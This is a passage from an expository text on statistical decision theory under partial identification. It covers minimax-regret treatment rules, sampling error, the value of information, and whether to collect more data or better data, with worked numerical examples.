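So far the planner has known Q exactly, but a real planner has only a sample drawn from it. Suppose the study covered 100 people, of whom 30 received A and succeeded, 30 received A and failed, 28 received B and succeeded, and 12 received B and failed. The sample shares match Q, but other distributions could also have produced this sample.

### Judging a rule over every possible sample

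Learning Q rules out states, but as Manski points out, a sample ordinarily does not. A sample rules out a state only if it could never occur in that state. One failure on A, for example, rules out every state in which A succeeds for everyone who received it. The sample of 100 is about 5,000 times as probable under Q as under Q′, the distribution in state s₄, but it could occur under either, so s₄ remains possible.

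Because the state space stays the same, Wald judged rules over the whole of it. If a rule, which he called a statistical decision function, assigns action c(ψ) to sample ψ, its expected welfare in state s is

Σ Q_s(ψ) · w(c(ψ), s),

where the sum runs over all possible samples. The planner works this out for every state in S and then applies one of the three criteria, with expected welfare in place of welfare.

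With two actions, a rule's expected regret in a state is the probability that it leads to the worse action, multiplied by the welfare lost when it does. If B is better by 10 points and a rule leads to A in 20% of samples, the expected regret is 2 points. A conventional hypothesis test does not depend on the size of the loss. It limits the probability of wrongly replacing A with B, usually to 5%, and allows a high probability of the opposite mistake. Manski reports a comparison, made with Alex Tetenov, for a randomised trial with 145 patients on each treatment. The largest expected regret was 1 percentage point when choosing the treatment with the higher success rate in the trial, and 5 points when choosing by the test, because the test often leads to keeping A when B is considerably better.

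Many Bayesians object to judging a rule by samples that the planner did not draw. James Berger, who holds that a decision should depend only on the data at hand, calls minimising average loss over samples "rather bizarre". Manski replies that anyone designing a study has to consider samples that do not exist yet. For a planner with a single prior, the dispute has little practical effect, because both approaches lead to the same action. *Producing Policy Recommendations* acknowledges that a guarantee about the average over samples does not establish how good the recommendation from one particular sample is.

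### Treating a confidence set as the state space

Wald's theory gives a planner no reason to discard the states outside a 95% confidence set, because they could also have produced the data. Treating the set as if it were S(Q) is much easier than comparing rules over all samples, but it ignores those states. The 95% is how often such sets contain the true state, and it doesn't measure how much welfare the planner loses when they don't.

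Suppose an ideal randomised trial estimates B's advantage over A at 1 point, with a standard error of 1 point, and the true advantage could be of any size or sign. If the planner applies the minimax-regret formula to a confidence interval, the share given B depends on the conventional choice of confidence level. The 95% interval runs from −0.96 to 2.96, so the share is 2.96 / (0.96 + 2.96), or 76%. The share is 69% with a 99% interval and 100% with a 68% interval, which runs from 0 to 2.

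The shortcut, splitting according to the 95% interval, also does worse over the full state space. Its largest expected regret is 0.27 points, compared with 0.17 for giving everyone B after a positive estimate and A after a negative one.

Manski allows that decisions based on confidence sets may be convenient, but thinks planners should judge them, like any other rule, over the full state space. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* leaves open how well they perform and suggests that planners should not fix the confidence level at 95% in advance. An argument against judging rules over the full state space is that a rule's largest regret may occur in a state that is very implausible given the sample. *Producing Policy Recommendations* suggests that a planner could recalculate the worst case after seeing the data, mixing minimax and Bayesian reasoning.

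### Why a known distribution sets a ceiling

Comparing rules over all samples and all states is often difficult. Working out the best performance with Q known is usually much easier, and no rule based on a finite sample can do better under maximin or minimax regret.

In the treatment example with no assumptions about the unseen outcomes, the sample has the same distribution in every state in S(Q), so any given rule gives B to the same average share of the population, δ, in all of them. As the previous section showed, the largest regret over these states is at least 0.244 for every δ, and a planner who knows Q reaches that minimum by giving B to 58% of the population. Including the other states in S cannot lower the maximum, so the 0.244 bound holds for any sample size.

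For maximin, the same reasoning shows that no rule can guarantee a success rate above 0.30 over the states in S(Q).

The limit applies only if the planner who knows Q can also split the population or hold a lottery. Otherwise, that planner's best choice is to give everyone B, with a largest regret of 0.42. A rule based on a sample can have a lower expected regret, because chance variation in the sample acts as a lottery.

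Expected welfare is different, because learning the distribution of the data can lower it. Suppose the planner gives the four states on the earlier list probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. Before the study, the best choice is B, with an expected success rate of 0.64. If the planner then learns that the distribution is Q′, they can rule out the two states in which B would have succeeded for 70% of people, and the best choice becomes A, with an expected rate of only 0.60. If they learn that it is Q, the expected rate rises to 0.675. Before the study, the planner's expected rate from learning the distribution is therefore 0.66. No rule based on a sample can exceed 0.66 on average, even though a planner who learns Q′ expects a lower success rate than before the study.

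### Plugging the sample into the formula

The simplest way to use a sample is to put its frequencies into the formula that applies when Q is known. Under the minimax-regret formula with no assumptions, the fraction of people assigned to B equals the share who succeeded on B or failed on A, which is 58% in the sample of 100. Another sample from the same population might have given 52% or 63%.

In 2007 Manski proved that these errors do not increase the largest expected regret. The sample share is unbiased, so its average over all possible samples is exactly 0.58. In any given state, welfare changes in proportion to the share, so equally large errors in opposite directions have equal and opposite effects on welfare. The expected regret is therefore the same as if the planner had used 0.58 every time, and it equals 0.244 in either of the worst states.

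The argument does not depend on the sample size, so one observation is enough. The planner draws one person from the study and gives everyone B if that person succeeded on B or failed on A, and A otherwise. Everyone gets B with probability 0.58 under this rule, and the largest expected regret is again 0.244. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* calls it a curious implication that a larger sample has no advantage by this criterion.

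To show what lies behind the averages, the table gives the regret the planner could experience in the state that is worst for A.

| People in the sample | Share given B, in 95% of samples | Regret in those samples | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 100% | 0.58 or 0 | 0.244 |
| 100 | 48% to 68% | 0.19 to 0.30 | 0.244 |
| 10,000 | 57% to 59% | 0.24 to 0.25 | 0.244 |

With one person, the two outcomes are the only possible samples. A planner who decides once and cares about the actual result has a good reason to prefer a sample of 10,000 people to a sample of one. The criterion does not reflect this because it averages over samples before taking the worst state. The same difference arose earlier between dividing a population and drawing once for everyone.

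If the planner cannot split the population or hold a lottery, they might give everyone B when the sample share is above one half and A when it is below. Manski calculated the largest expected regret of this rule over all possible distributions. It was 0.25 with one person, about 0.34 with 25 and about 0.40 with 100, and it approaches 0.50 as the sample grows. The rule gets worse with more data because its choice becomes more predictable. Suppose the true share is 0.49. With a very large sample, the planner almost always gives everyone A and so risks losing 49 points, whereas a small sample leads to B about half the time. A planner with a large sample could get the same protection by using a random number, so this is no reason to discard data. If the rules forbid using a random number, it is hard to see why the same randomness from a small sample should be acceptable.

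The exact result also requires the formula to be a simple average of quantities the study records. With the two clinics, the lower limit for A's success rate is the larger of two numbers. If the planner estimates both and takes the larger, the estimated limit is too high on average, and the share calculated from it is no longer unbiased. Manski knows of no other decision problem in which such an unbiased estimate exists.

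### Sampling error against the identification gap

In most problems, the planner has to weigh both sampling error and partial identification. In 2012 Stoye solved a problem that represents each with one number, and Qiu and Stoye present the solution in its simplest form. A study's estimate of B's advantage over A is normally distributed with mean μ and standard error s. The advantage that matters to the planner, μ*, may differ from μ by up to k in either direction. The planner knows s and k but not μ or μ*.

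The treatment example with a cap on selection has this form. Here μ is the raw difference between the success rates, and k is the cap r, because the true advantage lies within r of the raw difference. The standard error is about 10 points in a study of 100 people and about 1 point in a study of 10,000.

The minimax-regret rule depends on how k compares with s. If k is at most s√(π/2), or about 1.25s, the planner should follow the sign of the estimate, giving everyone B if it is positive and A if it is negative, just as if k were zero. If k is larger, the planner should split the population or randomise for some values of the estimate. With 100 people and a cap of 10 points, the planner should follow the sign of the estimate.

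The threshold comes from what happens when μ is close to zero. If μ = 0, B may be better by k or worse by k. The estimate has the same distribution in both cases, so any rule has an expected regret of at least k/2 in one of them. Following the sign achieves exactly k/2, because the estimate is positive half of the time. Now let μ differ slightly from zero. In the state where B is better by μ + k, the expected regret of following the sign is

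(μ + k) · Φ(−μ/s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At μ = 0, the slope of this expression is

1/2 − k / (s√(2π)),

which is positive if k is below 1.25s and negative if k is above it.

If the slope is negative, regret exceeds k/2 when μ is slightly below zero. B may then be better by almost k, but the estimate is usually negative, so everyone gets A. The planner can reduce this regret by giving some people B after a slightly negative estimate. If the slope is positive, regret is largest when μ is slightly above zero, and softening the rule would increase it by giving more people A.

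Suppose k = 2 and s = 1. Following the sign has a largest expected regret of 1.05, only slightly above the 1 achieved by the best rules. If a larger study reduces s to 0.1, the best rules still achieve 1, but the largest expected regret from following the sign rises to 1.76. It rises because the estimate now varies less by chance, and that variation had been limiting the regret.

Above the threshold, there is more than one best rule. One gives B to a share that rises in a straight line from 0 at an estimate of −k* to 1 at an estimate of k*, where k* is the positive solution of

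k* = k · [1 − 2Φ(−k*/s)].

For k = 2 and s = 1, k* is about 1.88. Another best rule gives B to a share

Φ( x / √(2k²/π − s²) ),

where x is the estimate. The last column of the table gives the share that would be best if the estimate were exactly μ, which is (x + k) / 2k for estimates between −k and k.

| Estimate | Straight-line rule | Normal-curve rule | Rule for a known μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
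| 1 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 1.9 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.975 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |

After an estimate of 1.9, the straight-line rule gives everyone B, although the true advantage could be slightly negative even if the estimate were exact. After an estimate of 2.5, the estimated bounds, 0.5 to 4.5, are entirely positive, but the normal-curve rule still gives A to 2% of people. In this problem, if the planner treats the estimate as the true μ and uses the last column, the largest expected regret is less than 0.1% above the minimum.

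### The Colombian college subsidy again

Qiu and Stoye used the straight-line rule to decide whether Colombia should have raised the ability threshold for its college subsidy. The earlier answer, which ignored sampling error and did not allow randomising, was to keep the old threshold. The estimated loss from raising it is about 6,400 dollars per excluded student, with a standard error of about 1,100 dollars. The planner should therefore follow the sign of the estimate if k is below about 1,400 dollars.

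The size of k depends on how far the threshold would rise and on how quickly the subsidy's effect on college attendance can change with a student's test score. If the threshold would rise by 8 points and the effect can change by at most half a percentage point per point of score, k is about 970 dollars. In every other case Qiu and Stoye considered, it is above 1,400 dollars. The table gives the probability with which the rule would raise the threshold.

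| Rise in the threshold | Limit of 0.5 | Limit of 1 | Limit of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 points | 0 | 5.9% | 20.6% |
| 38 points | 0 | 11.0% | 24.0% |

The rule randomises only where k exceeds the estimated loss, which means that raising the threshold might have saved money. In those cases k is at least six times the standard error. A bigger sample would hardly change the probabilities, which depend mostly on the limit the planner is willing to assume.

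Qiu and Stoye chose these limits somewhat arbitrarily, although even the smallest is larger than a rough guess based on the data. They also assumed that the estimate is normally distributed with a known standard error, and that the distribution of students' scores and wealth is known. They call these assumptions leaps of faith.

### What the usual criteria rule out

Wald's first requirement for a rule was that no other rule dominates it, a property statisticians call admissibility. This requirement is useful in point-identified problems. When k = 0, for example, following the sign of the estimate dominates tossing a coin, because it leads to the better treatment more than half the time whenever the treatments differ.

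Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025) showed in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that every rule is admissible under partial identification with normally distributed estimates. With k = 2, tossing a coin is admissible because μ could be 1 while B is worse by 1 point. Following the sign of the estimate would then lead to B 84% of the time, while the coin would lead to it only 50% of the time. Even giving everyone B after an estimate between −3 and −2, and A after any other estimate, is an admissible rule.

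Suppose, for contradiction, that one rule dominated another. For any μ close to zero, B is better in some states and worse in others, and the estimates have the same distribution in all of them. If the dominating rule gave B to a larger share on average, it would do worse in the states where A is better. If it gave B to a smaller share, it would do worse in the states where B is better. The two rules must therefore give B to the same average share for every such μ. With normally distributed estimates, this is possible only if the rules agree after almost every estimate, so neither dominates the other.

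The result can fail if some estimates are impossible in some states. Suppose an estimate can never miss μ by more than 1, and k = 1. An estimate above 2 then proves that B is better, and an estimate below −2 proves that A is. A planner who chooses the better option in those cases and tosses a coin otherwise dominates one who always tosses a coin. Dominance can eliminate the second planner's rule here because the sample rules out some states.

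Montiel Olea and colleagues find it encouraging that none of the rules economists have proposed for these problems is dominated. But deciding by coin flip isn't dominated either, so this requirement cannot help a planner choose a rule.

Maximin goes wrong in a different way. Suppose the planner knows how well A works and is considering B, which might be harmful. Any rule that sometimes leads to B does worse than always choosing A in the states where B does harm, so the maximin planner keeps A whatever the data show. Savage pointed out this fault in 1951. In the treatment example, the planner doesn't know how well either treatment works, and S includes a state in which neither ever succeeds. Every rule then guarantees a success rate of 0, so every rule is a maximin choice, and the 0.30 that A guarantees once Q is known doesn't affect the decision. Maximin is useful with sample data only if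 the planner can credibly exclude the most extreme states beforehand.

Minimax regret does respond to the data, but when k is large enough it has infinitely many solutions, because any weighted average of the straight-line and normal-curve rules is one. Two planners with the same data and the same criterion could therefore choose different shares. Montiel Olea and colleagues prefer the straight-line rule because it randomises over the smallest range of estimates, and many governments are reluctant to randomise. They also compared the rules by their largest regret at each value of μ, not just the worst one. The straight-line rule did better than the normal-curve rule for a wide range of values of k and s, and the coin is dominated on this measure. For a planner who needs only one defensible rule, these are good enough reasons to choose the straight-line rule.

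### Using several studies at once

Montiel Olea and colleagues consider a policymaker who has estimates of a policy's effect in several other countries and assumes that the effect in two countries can differ by no more than a constant times the difference in their characteristics. If the possible differences in effect are small compared with the sampling errors, the minimax-regret rule adopts the policy when a weighted sum of the estimates is positive, with more weight on more similar countries. If they are large, a minimax-regret rule uses only the estimate from the most similar country.

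In an example that Montiel Olea and colleagues calibrated to real data, the nearest country is at a distance of 7.5 and its estimate has a standard error of 3.9. The next is at 7.9, with a standard error of only 2.4. Ignoring the second country, as the rule does, can seem wasteful because it is almost as similar and its estimate is more precise. The rule ignores it because the largest regret occurs when the true effect is zero in all the other countries. In that case, the nearest country puts the tightest limit on the effect at home, and the others do not tighten it further. A planner who thinks that case unlikely may reasonably want to use the second estimate too.

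In *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, Kohei Yata derived exact minimax-regret rules for a much wider class of problems with two policies. The estimates must be normally distributed with known variances. Any average of two possible states must also be possible, and reversing all the effects in a possible state must give a possible state. This symmetry requirement excludes some natural assumptions, such as that each extra year of schooling adds less than the one before. The rule depends on a weighted sum of the data, and randomises only when the identified set is large relative to the sampling variance.

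Yata applied the rule to BRIGHT, a programme that built primary schools in 132 villages in Burkina Faso between 2005 and 2008. The education ministry had scored 293 villages and chosen those with the highest scores. Researchers can use the data to estimate the effect of a school on enrolment for villages near the cutoff, but can learn less about villages further below it. Yata assumed that enrolment changes only gradually with the score, and asked whether the government should also build schools in the top 20% of the villages that had missed out. Under the rule, the new schools would not be worth their cost for a plausible range of limits on how quickly enrolment can change.

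### What should happen as the sample grows

Exact rules like Yata's are rare, so econometricians usually study what happens as the sample grows. One possible requirement is that a rule approach the best performance achievable with Q known. Manski calls a rule uniformly regret consistent if its largest expected regret falls to zero as the sample grows. In a randomised trial, choosing the treatment with the higher observed success rate meets this standard. Under partial identification, regret cannot fall to zero, so Manski proposes requiring it to fall to the lowest level achievable with Q known.

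The plug-in share from the treatment example meets this standard at every sample size, but following the sign of the estimate does not. With k = 2, the largest regret from following the sign approaches 2 as s shrinks, while a planner who knew μ could keep the largest regret to 1. Manski describes the general study of regret consistency under partial identification as complex and largely still to be done.

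Regret consistency gives little guidance on which rule to use with the sample at hand. For point-identified problems, Hirano and Porter (2009) developed a large-sample theory that helps with this choice. If B is better by a fixed amount, a large enough sample will almost always show it. The decision is hard when the advantage is about as small as the standard error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for a sample of size n. The theory therefore considers advantages that shrink at the same rate, so that the decision stays hard however large the sample becomes.

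Under partial identification, the standard error shrinks as the sample grows but k does not, so in the limit the planner knows the bounds exactly and further data add nothing. Far too many rules are then equally good under this approach. Economists disagree about how to fix this problem, and their proposals can lead to different decisions.

Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. For each possible Q, the planner finds the largest regret of each action over S(Q). The planner then averages these regrets over the distributions that the data make plausible, for instance with the bootstrap (redrawing the sample many times by computer), and takes the action with the smallest average. The planner needs no prior for what the data cannot reveal, and the method works in problems where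 nobody can calculate an exact minimax-regret rule.

Averaging over the plausible values of a bound can also reverse the decision a planner would reach by plugging in the estimates. Suppose the planner cannot split the population, and knows that B could be worse than A by up to 9 points. B could be better by at most the smaller of two numbers, each estimated at 10 points by an independent study with a standard error of 3. A planner who plugs in the estimates compares 10 with 9 and chooses B. But the two true numbers are probably not equal, and only the smaller one matters. Averaged over the plausible values, the smaller number is about 8.3 points, which is less than 9, so the planner should choose A. Christensen and colleagues show that, by their criterion, any rule that behaves differently from theirs in large samples is worse. Such differences tend to arise where a bound is the smallest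 or largest of several estimates, as with the two clinics.

Christensen and colleagues tested their method on 14 randomised trials of job-training programmes, asking whether to offer a programme to young men and young women in Germany in 2010. For some groups, their choice differed from the plug-in choice. The results depend on an assumed limit on how much programmes' effects can differ between populations. Under the limit that earlier researchers had used, no value of the effect was possible, so Christensen and colleagues made the limit ten times as large.

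*Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, published in August 2026 by Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, objects that this approach changes the planner's loss. Suppose μ = 0 and k = 2, and the planner follows the sign of the estimate. In either extreme state, the estimate leads to the right treatment half of the time, so the expected regret, which is Wald's measure, is 1. Christensen and colleagues get 2 because they look for the worst state separately after each choice, even though the state does not change with the sample. Han Xu, also in 2026, kept the change in the loss but replaced the averaging over distributions with a worst case, and allowed randomised rules.

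Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye keep Wald's measure but let k shrink in proportion to the standard error s as the sample grows. They also concentrate on the hardest case, which in the simple problem is μ = 0. The limit is then the problem with a normal estimate and a gap of k, so the threshold of 1.25s and the rules above it apply approximately even when the data are not normal. The shrinking k is only a mathematical device, useful when k and s are of similar size in the planner's actual study. A drawback is that the theory is built around one hard case, while the other approaches can consider any case.

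The method of Christensen and colleagues suits a planner who must choose a single action and whose bounds depend on many estimates, since it can be carried out with a computer and little further theory. The rules based on k and s are better suited to a planner who can split the population and accepts Wald's measure. When the sample is so large that sampling error hardly matters, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye recommend putting the estimates into the formula for a known Q.

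## Judging whether to collect more data or different data

A planner may be able to pay for more evidence before acting. More data of the same kind bring the planner closer to knowing Q, while a different kind of data, such as a randomised trial, can rule out states that knowing Q would not. To decide which is worth paying for, the planner can work out how much each would improve the best result available under the chosen criterion.

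### The value of learning Q

The table does this for the treatment example, with no assumptions about the unseen outcomes and a planner who can split the population. An ideal randomised trial of unlimited size would give the planner the last column.

| Criterion | No data | Q known | Q and both success rates known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (guaranteed success rate) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 0.50 | 0.244 | 0 |
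| Expected welfare, flat priors | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

With no data, it is possible that neither treatment works for anyone, so the guaranteed success rate is 0. A could also work for everyone and B for no one, or the reverse. The minimax-regret planner therefore gives each treatment to half the population, which limits the largest regret to 50 percentage points. Knowing Q raises the guaranteed rate to 30% and, by the formula for splitting, cuts the largest regret to 24.4 points.

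Manski defines the value of learning Q as this improvement. Before the study, the planner does not know Q and so can only calculate a range for the improvement. Under minimax regret, the range in this example is 25 to 50 points. For any Q, the largest possible advantages of A and of B add up to 1, so the largest regret is their product, which cannot exceed one quarter. Under maximin, the improvement could be zero, because it might turn out that nobody in the study succeeded on either treatment.

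Learning Q can't make either of these two scores worse. It only rules out states, and with fewer states, an action's lowest welfare can't fall and its largest regret can't rise. But both scores describe worst cases, so patients may still do slightly worse. The planner gives B to 50% of the population with no data and to 58% once Q is known. If the true state is s₁, in which A is better, the success rate falls from 55% to 54.2%.

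Once the planner knows Q, a trial adds nothing to the maximin guarantee. In the worst state consistent with Q, A succeeds for 30% of people and B for 28%, so a trial that revealed this state would lead the planner to choose A and get a success rate of 30%. A maximin planner would therefore pay nothing for the trial, even though it might show that B succeeds for 88%. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that ignoring all data is optimal under maximin in a general class of problems with normally distributed estimates. This is a strong reason not to use maximin to decide how much to spend on research.

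### Bad news and free information

As the previous section showed, learning the distribution can lower expected welfare, because a study may bring bad news about how well the treatments work. Before the study, the planner has to weigh good and bad news by their probabilities. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, averaged in this way over the planner's own prior, free information never lowers expected welfare. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof. For each action c and each possible result k of the study, let

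f(c, k) = Σ π(s) · Q_s(k) · w(c, s),

where the sum runs over the states. This is what result k contributes to the expected welfare of c. A planner who doesn't see the result must take the same action whatever it is, and can achieve at most

max over c of Σ f(c, k),

with the sum running over the results. A planner who sees the result can choose the best action for each one, and achieves

Σ [ max over c of f(c, k) ].

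The second number is at least as large as the first, because the informed planner could take the same action after every result. The two are equal only if the same action is best after every result.

For example, suppose the four states in the list have prior probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, as in the previous section, and the study will reveal the distribution exactly.

| | If the study reveals Q | If it reveals Q′ | Total |
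|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Best action for each result | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.66 |

The study is worth running if it costs less than the value of its expected gain, which is two extra successes per 100 people treated. It has a 20% chance of revealing Q′, in which case the planner switches from B to A and gains 10 successes per 100 people. Otherwise the planner stays with B and gains nothing.

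Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why probabilities based on more evidence are a better guide to action. Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had proved the result in a note published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

The theorem applies to a planner who has a single prior, updates it by Bayes's rule and runs a study that does not itself change the state. It can fail for a planner with several priors, such as the earlier one with two advisers. Judged in advance, giving everyone A without a study scores 0.582 for that planner, while learning Q and then giving B scores 0.528, so the planner would refuse a free study. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) studies the value of information for planners whose priors all give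 the data the same probabilities, which excludes disagreements like the advisers' about how probable Q is.

### More records or a randomised trial

Once the planner knows Q, more records of the same kind have no value under any of the three criteria, but a trial of unlimited size would reduce the maximum regret to zero and raise the expected success rate by about five percentage points.

A real trial does not have to be large to do better than unlimited records. As the previous section reported, a trial with 145 patients on each treatment already brings the largest expected regret down to 1 point. Even a trial with one patient beats the records by this measure. Suppose a coin toss decides which treatment the patient receives. If it succeeds, the planner gives it to everyone, and if it fails, everyone gets the other treatment. When the success rates differ by Δ, this rule picks the worse treatment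 with probability (1 − Δ)/2, so its expected regret is

Δ(1 − Δ)/2,

which is at most 0.125. A planner who decides only once still has good reason to want more than one patient, but the result shows how much the planner gains from random assignment, compared with adding to records in which the doctors chose the treatments.

These figures assume that the participants are a random sample of the people the planner will treat. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, analyzes trials that can't reach part of the population, for instance because only volunteers take part. Let u be the share a trial cannot reach. If the two treatments do equally well among those it reaches, B could be better or worse than A by as much as u in the whole population, so the planner cannot guarantee a regret below u/2.

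Stoye found that the minimax-regret planner achieves exactly u/2 with a finite number of participants, and that adding more does not help by this criterion. The table gives the numbers that follow from his formulas when each outcome is a success or a failure.

| Share the trial cannot reach | Participants needed to reach the limit | Largest regret at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 15,400 | 0.005 |
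| 5% | about 570 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 127 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 25 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 |

This has the same cause as the threshold of 1.25s in the previous section. When 10% of the population is out of reach, a planner who already has 127 participants should spend the rest of the budget on reaching that 10%.

A planner may not know u either. Stoye showed that minimax-regret planners should assume the largest value of u they consider possible. If they cannot rule out that the participants represent none of the people to be treated, the minimax-regret choice is to toss a coin and ignore the results. In that case, finding out whom the participants represent may be worth more than recruiting more of them.

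### A survey with missing answers

*More Data or Better Data* (Dominitz and Manski, 2017) applies Wald's theory to a planner who must divide a fixed budget between two ways of sampling a population, a cheap one that leaves some outcomes missing and an expensive one that records them all. The planner wants to predict the average outcome, or to choose a single drug dose for everyone. The loss is the square of the error, so regret equals the mean squared error of the estimate. The paper makes no assumption about the missing outcomes.

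Suppose a survey asks a yes-or-no question and 20% of people do not answer. If a share m of those who answer say yes, the share in the whole population lies between 0.8m and 0.8m + 0.2. Dominitz and Manski use the midpoint, 0.8m + 0.1, as the estimate. If all the missing answers would have been yes, or all no, the midpoint is wrong by 0.1. Its worst-case squared error is therefore 0.01 however large the sample, and with N answers it is

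0.01 + 0.16/N.

If n people are sampled at random and all of them answer, the share who say yes has a worst-case squared error of 1/(4n). With 25 people this is 0.01, so 25 complete answers do as well as any number of answers from the cheap survey. The planner needs only 16 if they move the estimate slightly towards one half, using the method that Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann showed in 1950 to be best.

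The better choice depends on the budget. Let c₁ be the cost of an answer in the cheap survey and c₂ the cost in the complete one. With a share u missing, the two surveys are equally good at a budget of

[c₂ − (1 − u)² · c₁] / u²,

and the complete survey is better at any larger budget. If the costs are 20 and 100 dollars and 20% of answers are missing, the threshold is 2,180 dollars, which would pay for 109 cheap answers or about 22 complete ones. If a complete answer costs 1,000 dollars, the threshold rises to 24,680 dollars, or 1,234 cheap answers. Dominitz and Manski (2018), in *More data or better data*, a summary for general readers, conclude that better data can become the right choice long before a sample reaches the thousands. They doubt that pollsters would have forecast the Brexit vote or Donald Trump's election noticeably better by surveying more people.

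Combining the two surveys can give a lower worst-case error than spending the whole budget on either one. Suppose the planner has 3,600 dollars, and a cheap answer costs 20 dollars and a complete one 100. The planner could buy 180 cheap answers, with a worst-case squared error of 0.0109, or 36 complete ones, with an error of 0.0069. Buying 15 cheap answers and 33 complete ones, pooling them and using the midpoint gives about 0.0058. Dominitz and Manski note that pooling may not be the best method, because it discards information about which answers came from which survey.

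They found the same pattern for imprecise measurements. If a cheap device shows only which quarter of the scale contains a patient's ideal dose, the worst-case squared error is at least 1/64 however many readings are taken, and 16 exact measurements do as well. If the device divides the scale into M equal intervals instead of four, M² exact measurements are enough to match it.

Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey had reached a similar conclusion in 1954, when they reviewed Alfred Kinsey's study of male sexual behaviour. They advised spending much more to interview one person who had refused than to interview a new subject. Interviewing a new subject reduces only the sampling error, while interviewing someone who had refused also reduces the largest possible bias from refusals.

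The comparison depends on how much the planner assumes about the missing answers. Suppose the share of yes answers among nonrespondents is within 10 points of the share among respondents. Apart from sampling error, the respondents' share then differs from the whole population's by at most 2 points, a squared error of at most 0.0004. Matching that would take 625 complete answers instead of 25. If the planner can justify treating the answers as missing at random, the cheap survey has no bias and more answers of the same kind are always useful. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that other loss functions and criteria can also give different results, and they consider this a virtue because the planner must then say what the data are for.

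Before paying for a complete survey, the planner could try to learn how much nonrespondents differ from respondents. For election polls, Dominitz and Manski suggest combining follow-up studies of nonrespondents with election results.

In the same paper, revised in May 2026, Dominitz and Manski ask whether artificial superintelligence could solve missing-data problems better than people can. They argue on logical grounds that if two surviving states imply the same data, no reasoner with only those data and the same assumptions can tell them apart, however intelligent it is. In the treatment example, the limit of 0.244 applies to a machine as much as to a person. Whether a machine could find better-supported assumptions or cheaper ways of getting new data is a separate, empirical question. They judged that systems based on current machine learning will not outperform people at developing credible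 assumptions. They based this judgement on published methods, which mostly fill in missing values as if they were missing at random, and allowed that companies might have better unpublished methods or that a new kind of AI might succeed. Later systems could prove the judgement wrong without affecting the logical limit.

### Choosing which experiment to run

A planner choosing among many experiments has to predict how useful each would be before seeing its results. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (Maringgele and Etesami, 2026) measures usefulness by the least an experiment could narrow the bounds. In the paper's example, 20% of people received a treatment and recovered, 10% received it and did not recover, 30% recovered without it, and 40% neither received it nor recovered. The unknown is the share of people who would recover with the treatment but not without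 it, and the data allow any value from 0 to 0.6. An experiment that measures the recovery rate if everyone were treated guarantees an interval no wider than 0.5, and so does one that measures the rate if no one were treated. Running both guarantees a width of at most 0.4.

Maringgele and Etesami prove that an experiment can never widen the worst-case interval, and that finding the best set of experiments within a budget is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. But simple checks on which variables affect which others ruled out between 50% and 88% of candidate experiments on average.

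Other recent papers also plan data collection in advance. *Learning What to Learn* (2025) chooses an experiment whose results a researcher will combine with possibly biased estimates from existing data. It scores each design by the larger of two measures, one of excess variance and one of excess bias. *Better Measurement or Larger Samples* (2026) considers a policymaker who tailors a policy to a characteristic that is hard to measure, and gives conditions under which measuring it more precisely is better than adding people to the sample. In *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (2026), a researcher estimating averages divides a budget among sources to maximise the effective sample size, roughly the number of ideal observations that would be as informative as the data.

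For a planner choosing between treatments, the largest regret is a better measure than the width of an interval, because the better choice may be clear even when the interval is wide. Suppose the planner in the treatment example knows Q but can afford to test only one treatment, on a large random sample of the population. If the planner tests A, the result that leaves the most regret is a success rate of 58%. B could then be better or worse by up to 30 points, and a half-and-half split has a largest regret of 0.15. If the planner tests B, the worst result is a success rate of 50%, which leaves A better or worse by up to 20 points and a largest regret of 0.10. The planner should therefore test B, the treatment the records give less information about. Testing A as well would remove the remaining regret, so the planner must judge whether avoiding a possible loss of up to 10 points is worth the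 cost of a second test.
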